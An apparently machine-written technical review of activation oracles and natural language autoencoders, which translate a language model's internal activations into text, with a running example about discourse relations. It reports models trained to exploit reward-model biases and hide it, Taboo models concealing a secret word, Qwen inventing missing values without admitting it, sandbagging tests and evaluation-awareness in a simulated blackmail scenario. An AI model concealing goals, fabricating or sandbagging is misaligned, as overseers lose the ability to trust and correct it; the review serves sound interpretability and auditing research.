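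The oracles also confidently invented answers. When asked about the assistant's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained it with an unrelated story about making a brand name memorable. On another test, the PastLens oracles with 2 and 3 million training sequences tried to reproduce the preceding tokens instead of answering the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the later question training did not override this earlier behavior. They add that their simple recipe, with a single narrow question dataset, probably made rewording and invention worse.

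Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle more varied training, but report that it also often guesses wrong. They did not train it to express uncertainty, so it answers even when it has low confidence. Sampling several answers can help. On the Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Agreement is weaker evidence when the question suggests an answer, because the suggestion affects every sample.

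Yes-or-no questions have a further problem, which is that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery in a model's reasoning, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then looked at the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No":

s = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

A random positive case had a higher s than a random negative one 83% of the time, so the oracle had much more information than its answers revealed. Suppose someone asks whether a writer is conceding a point, and s is −1 for a concession and −3 for a piece of evidence. The oracle answers "No" both times, but its scores still rank the two correctly. Researchers testing oracles on discourse relations should therefore record the scores as well as the answers.

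### Asking about a discourse relation

Questions directly target the property of interest, which a free description can miss. A free description of the activation at the end of [2] in the night-bus passage might mention buses, empty seats and local politics but leave out whether the writer is conceding a point. Researchers can also ask the same question about hundreds of passages, which makes the answers easy to compare with annotators' labels.

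The objection to this method is that the question indicates what to look for. "Which objection is the writer conceding?" implies that there is an objection and that the writer concedes it. An oracle that recovered only the words "empty" and "seats" could guess the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider an unprompted statement stronger evidence. They also note that researchers often don't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message. According to descriptions written without a question, the model was treating the user as Russian well before it replied, and it is hard to think of a question that would have revealed this.

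Researchers can measure how well an oracle answers from the question alone. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) built an oracle for an image generator and tested it without activations and with activations shuffled between questions. Accuracy was consistently low in both conditions, so the oracle's normal answers depended on receiving the right activations. A similar test for the concession question would measure how often an oracle names an objection when its activations come from a recipe.

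None of the tests described here uses annotated discourse relations or argument structure. Backtracking is the closest of AObench's 11 tasks, and the Universal Activation Verbalizer's gist task covers what a text is about but not how its sentences support each other. Claims about what oracles can report about discourse relations or argument structure are therefore extrapolated from tests on personas, topics and facts.

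One of the AObench tasks could be adapted to the night-bus passage. Bauer and colleagues take identical tokens that follow different contexts, give the oracle only the activations from those tokens, and check whether its answers differ meaningfully. Reversing the passage's opening claim turns the third sentence from support into a counterargument. Because the question and the tokens would be the same in both versions, a correct change in the oracle's answer would show that the context had reached those activations. It would not show that the model had computed the relation between the sentences, because the oracle might recover the opening sentence from the activations and infer the relation itself.

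## Autoencoders that describe an activation in a paragraph

The wording of a question can suggest an answer, which is a reason to have a model describe an activation without being asked a question. But no dataset of activations with correct descriptions exists for training such a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, avoid needing one by training two models together. A verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

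The paragraphs often mention a text's genre, its register or where its argument is heading. However, the verbalizer learns much of this vocabulary before reconstruction training begins, from summaries that another model wrote without access to any activations, so it is unclear how much a phrase like "counterargument expected" reveals about the target model.

### Verbalizer and reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the target model. The prompt describes the verbalizer as a researcher studying activation vectors and requests four or five text snippets about one vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation by replacing the embedding of a special token in the prompt (the token's vector at the model's input). In open models, they first scale the activation up to well beyond the size of a normal embedding. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers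 almost unchanged and so reaches the layers that can process it. The verbalizer then generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the explanation in a short prompt that presents the explanation as a text to summarize. A learned linear map with an offset then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Because the reconstructor is a model that processes text, the verbalizer can improve the estimate by quoting the original passage.

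Training minimizes the reconstruction error

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖², with z ~ AV(h) and ĥ = AR(z)

where h is the original activation, AV the verbalizer, z the explanation it samples, AR the reconstructor and ĥ the reconstruction. E averages over activations and explanations. All activations have length 1 after rescaling, so an explanation only has to convey an activation's direction.

### The fraction of variance explained

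Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality with the same FVE as for SAEs, here in terms of the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − ĥ‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their reconstructions are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, 0.8). The squared errors are 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 and 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40, which average 0.24. The mean activation is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each activation is 0.5. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52.

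Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after a preparatory stage called the warm start, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount.

An explanation can omit a discourse relation and still have a high FVE. Suppose 2% of the variance at the full stop after [3] in the night-bus passage depends on whether [3] supports or undermines the opening claim. Omitting that relation would then lower the FVE by at most 0.02.

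An explanation can also be wrong and still allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. For example, if the verbalizer called every concession a "rebuttal", the reconstructor could learn that the word meant "concession" and recover the activations equally well, but human readers would be misled.

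Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, adds that the loss involves only one activation at a time, so training never rewards an explanation for ruling out a similar but false one. He tested this with a released NLA. The reconstructor turned alternative explanations into vectors, and he compared each vector with the real activation. The verbalizer's explanation produced a closer match than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, the original was closer only 60.2% of the time (n = 35). The standard error was 6.7 points, so this is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

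The false claims in this test were about the content of conversations, and Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's own explanations were true. But the problem would probably be at least as serious for discourse relations. Two explanations could also differ only in whether they describe [3] as evidence or as a concession.

### Two updates and a penalty

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. It receives an explanation, and each step adjusts its weights to bring the output closer to the real activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it samples discrete words, and the error does not pass back through them as a gradient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, with the negative reconstruction error as the reward:

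r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the training algorithm compares their rewards. If four explanations leave errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. The reward applies to the whole explanation, so a false claim can become more common because it appears alongside a useful one. Both models train on every batch, each with the other held fixed during the step.

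Nothing in the reconstruction error requires the explanation to be in readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as the FVE rose. The full objective therefore includes a penalty, which in its standard form gives

r(h, z) − β · KL(AV ‖ AV₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β is the weight of the penalty. According to Šekrst and Geld, AV₀ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. The penalty keeps the text readable, but it also favors the style and vocabulary of the warm start over alternatives that might describe the activation equally well.

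Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied a logarithm to the reward. In informal experiments without it, training was slower, but the explanations were substantially better written at the same FVE.

Others arrived at similar designs independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a "Consistency Lens" in writing in 2023. They also describe Chalnev's cycle-consistent activation oracles, which appeared at about the same time as their work. "Cycle-consistent" means that translating an activation into text and back should return the original activation. Chalnev's method combines a verbalizer and a reconstructor with a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. Šekrst and Geld's objection also applies to this method, because it rewards the same thing.

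### What the warm start teaches

An unmodified copy of the target model produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of an embedding. To prepare the verbalizer and the reconstructor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and saved the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 summarized each truncated text. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

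For these summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude to imagine a language model processing the text and list the four or five features most important to that model for predicting what comes next. They acknowledge that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. To limit the biases, they used mostly web-style text instead of chats, where Claude might have speculated about an assistant's motives.

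As inspiration, the prompt listed ten types of feature, each with an example. About six of them concern discourse-level properties, and together they cover all four groups:

| Type of feature | Example in the prompt, paraphrased | Discourse-level property |
|---|---|---|
| Logical or causal dependency | The text has given a cause, so an economic consequence must follow | Discourse relation |
| Genre | A medical case history has reached its assessment section | Document attribute |
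| Narrative or argumentative momentum | A thesis is complete, so evidence or a counterargument comes next | State of an argument |
| Dialogue context | A speaker broke off in a heated argument and will continue the same thought | Content not yet written |

The other two types are register, such as a formal academic tone, and the writer's stance, such as hedging with "may" and "possibly".

Claude wrote all of this from the text, so its summary describes what an experienced reader thinks a language model ought to represent. If the target model wrongly represented [2] in the night-bus passage as an attack on the bus, Claude would still call it a concession, and the verbalizer would learn to write "concession" for an activation that represents an attack.

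### The Joseon chronicle

One published example is an article about a purge at the Korean court of Joseon in 1519. The text breaks off in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary has five items, two of which concern the unfinished name. A third is about the state of the story, which has moved on from the arrests to the next day's cabinet meeting. A fourth is about an attribute of the document, its style as a formal historical chronicle. The remaining item is a prediction that the account of the meeting will include quoted speech, because earlier parts of the article did.

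All three discourse-level items are reasonable, but the target model may not have represented any of them at that token. The model can predict the rest of "Joseon" from little more than the preceding few words and the name's earlier occurrences. Claude was guessing when it said that the model expected quoted speech several sentences later.

The verbalizer could still learn to produce such items because topic and style are correlated. If most texts about the Joseon court are formal chronicles, the verbalizer can write "formal historical chronicle style" from an activation that indicates only "Joseon" and usually be right. The warm start would reward this guess just as it would reward reading the style from the activation.

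### What reconstruction adds

FVE roughly doubles between the warm start and the end of training, so the final explanations carry much more information that the reconstructor can use. It is harder to tell what this information is.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the explanations keep the style of Claude's summaries throughout, with short paragraphs and topic headings. In one example, Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot. The explanation of the activation after the first line begins with the heading "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" and ends with a paragraph on the final token and how the joke might continue. This ending matches Claude's instructions for the warm start, which required the last item to describe the end of the text.

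Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a similar layout for the released open models, with two paragraphs about the wider context followed by one about the token itself. They also gave the verbalizer the directions of individual SAE features, which it had not been trained on. For some features, the explanations matched the texts on which the feature was most active. They then scored existing feature labels by their similarity to the explanations, and found that using only the last paragraph worked slightly better. They stress that all this was unscientific, but it suggests that the context paragraphs are not always the most informative about a given vector.

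To measure whether the explanations became more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five evaluations whose answers they already knew. These include Classification, CoT Hints and Safety Sandbagging, which concerns an assistant's reasons for its answer. They ran the evaluations at several stages of training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Performance improved with training in all three models, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five evaluations, so FVE is a poor guide to which of two models has the more informative explanations.

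The Opus NLA improved only from 83% to 86% on Classification, so it had already learned most of what this test measures during the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the gain may be small because the activation lacks the information, the test is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words. They also point out that a language model with the full text would probably score high on all five evaluations. The improvements therefore do not show that the explanations contain anything beyond what is in the text. The paper reports no separate result for discourse relations.

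An auditing experiment provides better evidence that reconstruction adds something new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. This version had learned to exploit the biases and hide that it did. Although the NLA was trained only on generic text, its explanations mentioned reward-model bias more often as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through, and sometimes named the fictional study. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts with the explanations and under 3% without them.

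Claude's summaries of generic text can't have taught the verbalizer about the fictional study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained that knowledge. Reconstruction training may have made it better at reading the activations, or more likely to state information already in its weights. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias.

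A more direct test for discourse would compare two NLAs, one trained from the published warm start and the other from a warm start whose summaries never mention genre, argument or register. If the second verbalizer began to describe argument structure during reinforcement learning, that would show that reconstruction rewards such descriptions. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the KL penalty discourages vocabulary that the warm start did not include.

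### A user taken for a Russian speaker

The paper's most convincing example of an explanation that goes beyond the text is from Opus 4.6 replying in Russian to an English message. A user's first language is a fact about the author, and a judge who graded the explanation against the English text alone would probably reject "the user is really Russian" as unsupported.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally switched to other languages too, including Spanish and Arabic. In the Russian example, the mention of vodka in the user's message doesn't seem to have caused the switch. The explanations referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "champagne".

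They then examined five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations consistently mentioned the language of the reply, starting well before the model began to write in it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming foreign languages at random.

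The early and persistent references suggested that the model switched languages because someone had translated foreign prompts in its training data into English but left the responses in the original language. Such data would have taught the model to look for signs of the user's "real" language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data of this kind. This is strong evidence for their explanation, although an English prompt with a Russian reply might have led them to suspect the data even without an NLA.

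The evidence for when the model identified the user as Russian is weaker, because it comes mainly from the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they typically build their verbalizers from early snapshots of Claude models. If the snapshot used here had already been trained on the faulty data, the verbalizer would have had the same tendency as the target. It could then have recovered some of the English message from the activation and inferred that the writer was Russian, even if the target had not. Repeating the count with a verbalizer that had never been trained on the faulty data would help to show whether the inference came from the target or the verbalizer.

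### Limits on what an explanation can show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as a black box. It doesn't show which part of an activation led to a claim, and like an oracle, it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is less likely to add such inferences because it can do little reasoning of its own, but it misses information that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

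They find the length limit somewhat reassuring. An explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, so the verbalizer can't reproduce a whole text. They did find partial text inversion, with some sentences quoted verbatim. The limit also doesn't stop the verbalizer from copying a short passage in full, such as the night-bus passage, which has about 44 tokens. The explanations also invent details, so even an apparent quotation may not come from the text.

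Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model cannot describe. An NLA would also miss a discourse relation that exists only in the attention between two sentences, as would a probe on a single activation.

The method takes a lot of computation, which limits how much of a text anyone can examine. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Explaining every token of the night-bus passage would take about 22,000 tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, since a text of that length would already require around five million tokens of output. Researchers therefore have to choose in advance which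 positions in a long document to explain.

### Describing the difference between two activations

An explanation of a whole activation can be mostly about context. Subtracting one activation from another removes what they have in common. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers trained only on single activations can describe the difference. The experiments used the released NLAs for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

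The simplest experiment used arithmetic on the activations for words. For example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give something close to "queen". For 30,176 such combinations, the explanations named the expected word 80–87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. As a control, Blasi Núñez and colleagues kept only the cases where the activation for the second added word ("woman" here) had never produced the expected word by itself. The explanations still named the expected word 77–82% of the time.

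They then compared models with fine-tuned copies of themselves:

Δh = h(x; fine-tuned) − h(x; original)

Both models process the same prompt x, and both activations come from the same position. The method works only if the original NLA can still describe the copy's activations. For lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Gemma, the FVE fell only slightly or rose. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. For a version of Qwen with extensive further training on code, the NLA became unusable.

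The main test used Taboo models, which hint at a secret word but must not reveal it. For most of these models, the explanation at one or more positions included the secret word, even though the prompts were neutral. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so each model's activations there were the same for every prompt. Some matches were accidental, since the verbalizer produced "book" for nearly every model.

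The secret word is a single fact, while concealing it is a pattern in how the model behaves over a conversation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted words such as "hint" and "secret" as signs that an explanation had detected the concealment. These words mostly appeared at different positions from the secret word itself, perhaps because a short explanation has room for only the dominant concept. Further training on differences strengthened this effect in one model. The reward had a bonus for naming the correct word:

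r = r_rec + α · m

where r_rec is the reconstruction reward, m is 1 if the explanation contains the word and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. On copies of Qwen that were not part of the training, explanations named the secret word more often by an average of 26.4 percentage points, but mentioned concealment less often by 9.0 points. In Gemma 3 12B, both rates rose, by 4.2 and 9.4 points.

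A harder test involved three copies of Qwen fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An automated agent used the explanations to try to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and received a grade from 1 to 5. The average was 2.67 with the NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle. An older method that combines several techniques scored 3.55, and an agent that could only chat with the models scored 1.80.

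Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the verbalizer's tendency to open with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Nearly all the explanations had similar labels, and the agent mistook them for the main finding. Both models had processed the same prompt, so its genre should largely have cancelled out in the subtraction. Fine-tuning on advice may have moved the copies toward the format of an advice article, but labels this common seem more like a pattern the verbalizer learned in training. A genre label at the start of an ordinary explanation may therefore also be weak evidence about the activation.

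Subtraction could also be useful for studying discourse relations. A researcher could take the activation at the full stop after [3] in the night-bus passage and subtract the activation at the same point in the version with the opposite opening claim, which [3] counts against. The difference would still include traces of the changed opening, so the researcher would need a control pair whose openings differ in wording but agree about the bus. The researcher would also need to check the size of the difference, because the method rescales every vector to a standard length and the verbalizer would write a full explanation even if the two activations were almost identical. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted activations from different texts only for single words, and whether the method works for whole passages remains untested.

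## Explaining spans, documents and long transcripts

An NLA explains one activation at a time, but a model reading a newspaper column produces a thousand or more at every layer. Explaining them all takes too much compute, and a property such as genre may be only weakly represented at each position. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore tried giving verbalizers activations from several layers, activations from several positions, and the average activation over a whole stretch of text.

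The experiments all use Qwen3-8B as the model being explained, and the baseline is an ordinary NLA that reads layer 24. The wider inputs help with some properties of whole documents. But the more text an explanation draws on, the harder it is to tell whether Qwen or the verbalizer combined the information.

### Several layers at one position

An NLA that reads only layer 24 can miss information that the model computes earlier and later overwrites. Evidence for this comes from "Taboo" models, which conceal a word as players do in the board game of the same name. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created them in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* by fine-tuning 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each on conversations in which an assistant gives hints about one secret noun and a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The noun never occurs in the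 training conversations or the prompts, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give, and an explanation that names the noun can't have copied it from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing used 20 Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B that Karvonen and colleagues had released. For six of the secret words, including "snow" and "moon", the baseline NLA named the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, although its training had included only layer 24. They then trained a multilayer NLA whose verbalizer receives 28 activations,

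(h_8(t), h_9(t), …, h_35(t))

where h_ℓ(t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The reconstructor still has to recover only h_24(t), because reconstructing more layers brought no clear benefit.

The multilayer version did better on those six words. It also did better when the researchers added a concept's direction to Qwen's activations at layer 12 and checked whether the explanation mentioned the concept. This second gain didn't surprise them, since the verbalizer now receives layer 12 itself. On the other tests, the multilayer version roughly matched or beat the baseline. It might also be able to describe a discourse relation that the model represents only in its middle layers. But all 28 activations come from one token, so describing a property that extends over a span also requires activations from other positions.

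### Earlier positions through attention

To include the text before position t, Bazzani and Mossing added one more vector:

z(t) = softmax(τ q̂ K̂ᵀ) V

q̂ = h_24(t) / ‖h_24(t)‖, K = H_t W_Kᵀ, V = H_t W_Vᵀ

H_t lists the layer-24 activations of all earlier positions, one per row, and K̂ is K with every row rescaled to length 1. Training sets the matrices W_K and W_V and the number τ. The product q̂K̂ᵀ contains one cosine similarity for each earlier position, the softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1, and z(t) is the weighted average of the rows of V. If three earlier positions have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and τ is 5, the weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so z(t) mostly reflects the most similar position. With τ = 0, each weight would be 1/3 and z(t) would be an ordinary average.

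The verbalizer now receives 29 vectors, and the reconstruction target is still h_24(t). This version was better than the multilayer NLA at identifying the historical period of a text and did about equally well on everything else. This result would be expected if evidence about the period accumulates over many positions.

Attention pooling could help the verbalizer describe discourse relations. When it describes the full stop after [3] in the night-bus passage, the pooler could give a large weight to the opening claim, and the explanation could connect the two sentences. However, W_K and W_V belong to the explaining system, so Qwen itself may never have linked the two. The same problem arises with an oracle that reads several activations.

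The training objective also limits the benefit. Information about earlier sentences raises the verbalizer's reward only if it helps reconstruct the activation at position t. If Qwen's activation at that position did not encode the opening claim, mentioning the claim would probably not raise the reward, even if z(t) contained it.

### Twelve positions at once

Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the verbalizer 12 consecutive activations as separate inputs, with the last one as the reconstruction target. This NLA, too, was better than the baseline on historical period. It did not clearly differ from the baseline on the other tests, except that it did worse on Taboo early in training.

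The twelve-position NLA's explanations copied much more of the text than the baseline's, quoting an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens verbatim, compared with 2.8. To test how much such quotations could help reconstruction, the researchers trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so a verbalizer that simply repeated those tokens could achieve most of the NLA's score. Bazzani and Mossing do not consider this a major problem at present, because the copying did not lower the scores on their evaluations.

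If the last 12 tokens are enough to explain 64% of an activation's variance, at most 36% depends on anything before them. In the night-bus passage, the last 12 tokens are the recommendation in [4] and the words "way home." from [3]. Anything the final activation carries about the opening claim, the concession and the evidence has to fit into the remaining 36%, along with much of the information about topic and genre. These figures are averages over positions in web text, and the share that depends on earlier text may be larger at the end of an argument.

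### Averages over a window

Pooling by averaging addresses the cost most directly, since one explanation then covers a whole stretch of text. For a window of w positions that ends at t, Bazzani and Mossing computed

h̄_ℓ^(w)(t) = (1/w) Σ h_ℓ(t−i) / ‖h_ℓ(t−i)‖, for i = 0, …, w−1

so that each activation counts equally whatever its magnitude. Their multiscale NLA receives these averages for layers 8 to 35 and reconstructs the one for layer 24. During training, w was 1 in 75% of the examples. In the rest it was 4, 16, 64 or 256 with equal probability.

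Each explanation in these experiments is limited to 150 tokens, so explaining every position of a 10,000-token transcript would take up to 1.5 million tokens of output. Explaining non-overlapping windows of 64 positions instead would take 157 explanations, or up to about 24,000 tokens.

Averaging can dilute the information of interest. Suppose a property adds a fixed signal of size 1 to the activation at m of the 64 positions, and the rest of each activation is independent noise with standard deviation σ. In the average, the signal is m/64 and the noise has variance σ²/64, so its standard deviation is σ/8.

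| Positions with the signal | Signal in the average | Noise in the average | Signal-to-noise ratio, relative to one position with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | σ/8 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 1/8 | σ/8 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | σ/8 | 8 |

Averaging over 64 positions makes a signal at one position eight times harder to detect and a signal at every position eight times easier. It makes no difference for a signal at 8 positions. For a property that covers a continuous span of m positions, the signal-to-noise ratio grows as √w while the window of w positions lies within the span. Once the window is wider than the span, the ratio is m/√w and falls as the window widens, so the best window is as wide as the span.

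Neighboring activations are far from independent, as Lubana and colleagues found when they predicted most of a token's variance from the preceding text. If the noise at any two positions in the window had a correlation of 0.2, it would fall only to

σ √[(1 + 63 × 0.2) / 64] ≈ 0.46σ

A signal at every position would then become about twice as easy to detect, instead of eight times. For a signal at only one position, the signal-to-noise ratio would fall even further, to about 1/30 of its original value. Most of the remaining noise would come from what the positions share, such as the topic.

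Averaging over tokens should preserve properties like genre, but it may lose a discourse relation. For example, if Qwen represents the fact that the sentence answers an objection only at the full stop after [3], averaging over all 44 tokens of the night-bus passage reduces that signal to 1/44 of its original strength.

### Concealed words and fabricated passages

In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on the Taboo models, explanations mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Recovery of the word fell steadily as the window grew.

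A test on invented information gave the opposite result. The researchers wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or finding a citation, that Qwen could not complete because required information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing value without admitting it. They explained a window around the invented value, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each explanation indicated that the information was false. Explanations were about equally likely to do so at every position in the invented span. The success rate rose as the window widened, then fell once the window was wider than the span, as expected from the arithmetic.

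Fabrication is a property of a span, since it concerns how a statement relates to what happened earlier in the conversation. But the result is better evidence about pooling than about what Qwen represented. The transcript shows that the lookup had failed, so a verbalizer that recovered this could infer that the statement was fabricated. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on this test varied a lot between training runs, and they did not use the test to compare their versions of the NLA.

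Training on averages helped at the wider windows, where the multiscale NLA recovered more secret words and injected concepts than the multilayer NLA. On single positions, the two performed similarly on most tests, but the multiscale NLA did better on Taboo, and the researchers do not know why.

Extra positions can apparently make results worse even without averaging. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on Taboo with a single activation, and on the user-gender test they could do better with a short selection of positions than with the full sequence.

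Another option is to read every position separately and combine the results afterwards. Cywiński and colleagues did this with the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to an intermediate activation to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary. They averaged these probabilities over all positions of a response:

p̄(v) = (1/T) Σ_t p_t(v)

where p_t(v) is the probability of word v at position t, and T is the number of positions. Suppose the secret word has a probability of 0.6 at one of 50 positions and almost none elsewhere. Its average is only 0.012, but it can still rank above every other candidate, because the rest of the probability is divided among thousands of words. Words that the model actually wrote do not count.

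The secret word had the highest average in 16.5% of responses and was among the top five in 35%. A separate language model that read only the hints did better, guessing the word 54.5% of the time. The order of averaging and explaining also matters for discourse. Averaging first can erase a relation that occurs at only one full stop, whereas explaining first leaves one explanation that mentions it.

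### Authors' ages, periods and first languages

Bazzani and Mossing's most relevant experiments for passage-level content concern document attributes. They chose three that could help a model predict text, but that an assistant has probably not learned to report:

| Attribute | Texts | Possible answers | Positions explained per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's age | 901 blog posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 or older | 8 |
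| Historical period | 996 prose excerpts | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 | 4 |
| First language | 849 essays in English | Nine languages, including Thai, Urdu and English | 5 |

The researchers removed texts that state or directly imply the answer, and chose the positions at random. Opus 4.8 read the explanations of each text and estimated how strongly they pointed to each possible answer. Contradictory explanations earned partial credit.

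To test whether Qwen could have reported the attributes itself, they asked it about each one in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or eight explanations of each chosen position. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording. Given the text, Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen, though it was considerably less accurate on age than on the other two attributes.

Opus's success means that the texts contain the evidence about the author. The explanations made this evidence easier for Qwen to use, but did not add to it. Text inversion alone cannot account for the improvement, because an explanation that only repeated the text should not help Qwen more than the text itself. In this respect, the result is stronger than the classification and summary scores of most other methods.

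It is unclear whether the knowledge came from Qwen. As with the Joseon chronicle, the verbalizer may have learned such labels during the warm start, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of 500,000 positions in web documents.

However, all the scores rose sharply during the first 100 steps of reconstruction training, which used no descriptions from Sonnet. Reconstruction training apparently favors naming these attributes, at least at first. But it may only have made the verbalizer more often use labels it had learned from Sonnet. A useful control would be to train another copy of Qwen on the same descriptions, with the text instead of the activations as input, and then ask it about age, period and first language. If it did as well as Qwen did when given the explanations, the advantage would come from learning to describe texts.

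All three attributes belong to the text as a whole, and any part of it may contain evidence of them. The experiments therefore support the claim that explanations can report document attributes, but don't test whether they can report how two parts of a text are related.

### Losses with longer training

Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 steps and tracked the scores throughout, averaging them over 12 runs with four versions of the NLA. After the first 100 steps, scores on Taboo and on injected concepts kept rising for most of the training, but scores on historical period fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Scores also fell on a mathematics test, in which the explanation had to mention a plausible method for a problem that Qwen answered without written reasoning.

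Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported gains during training in all three of their Claude models. This decline is an important qualification because it shows that explanations can become less informative even as reconstruction improves.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information that contributes little to reconstruction with information that contributes more. Their explanations have at most 150 tokens, so including one piece of information leaves less room for others. Suppose naming the period of a text adds 0.005 to the FVE and quoting another phrase adds 0.01. Training then favors the phrase, even though a reader who wants to understand the passage would rather know the period.

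Other scores hardly changed after step 100. Longer training and wider inputs had no effect on scores for the author's age or for a test of whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. In such cases, the activations may contain no more of the relevant information. Scores on Taboo kept rising, which suggests that reconstruction rewards naming the secret word and that the verbalizer was still learning to do so.

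Argument structure may follow the same course as historical period, since a label such as "concedes an objection" probably helps little in reconstructing one activation. Nobody appears to have measured this. Anyone who trains an NLA to study discourse should therefore test several stages of training, because the final one may not be the best.

### Choosing which positions to explain

Researchers can also keep the ordinary NLA and explain only some positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they tested whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being evaluated. They explained 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as positive if any of the 50 explanations mentioned an evaluation. If a proportion p of the positions would produce such an explanation, the chance of finding at least one is

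1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

For p = 1%, this is about 40%. In a simulated blackmail scenario, suspicion appeared in the explanations for fewer transcripts than in the model's own writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the sampling, since the written remarks took up only a small part of several thousand tokens. But they also found no sign of suspicion in the explanations of tokens right next to the remarks, so more samples might not have helped.

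The same formula applies to errors. If one explanation in a thousand mentions an evaluation for no good reason, about 5% of transcripts will be falsely counted as positive. A rule that counts a transcript as positive after a single mention becomes less reliable as the number of explanations grows.

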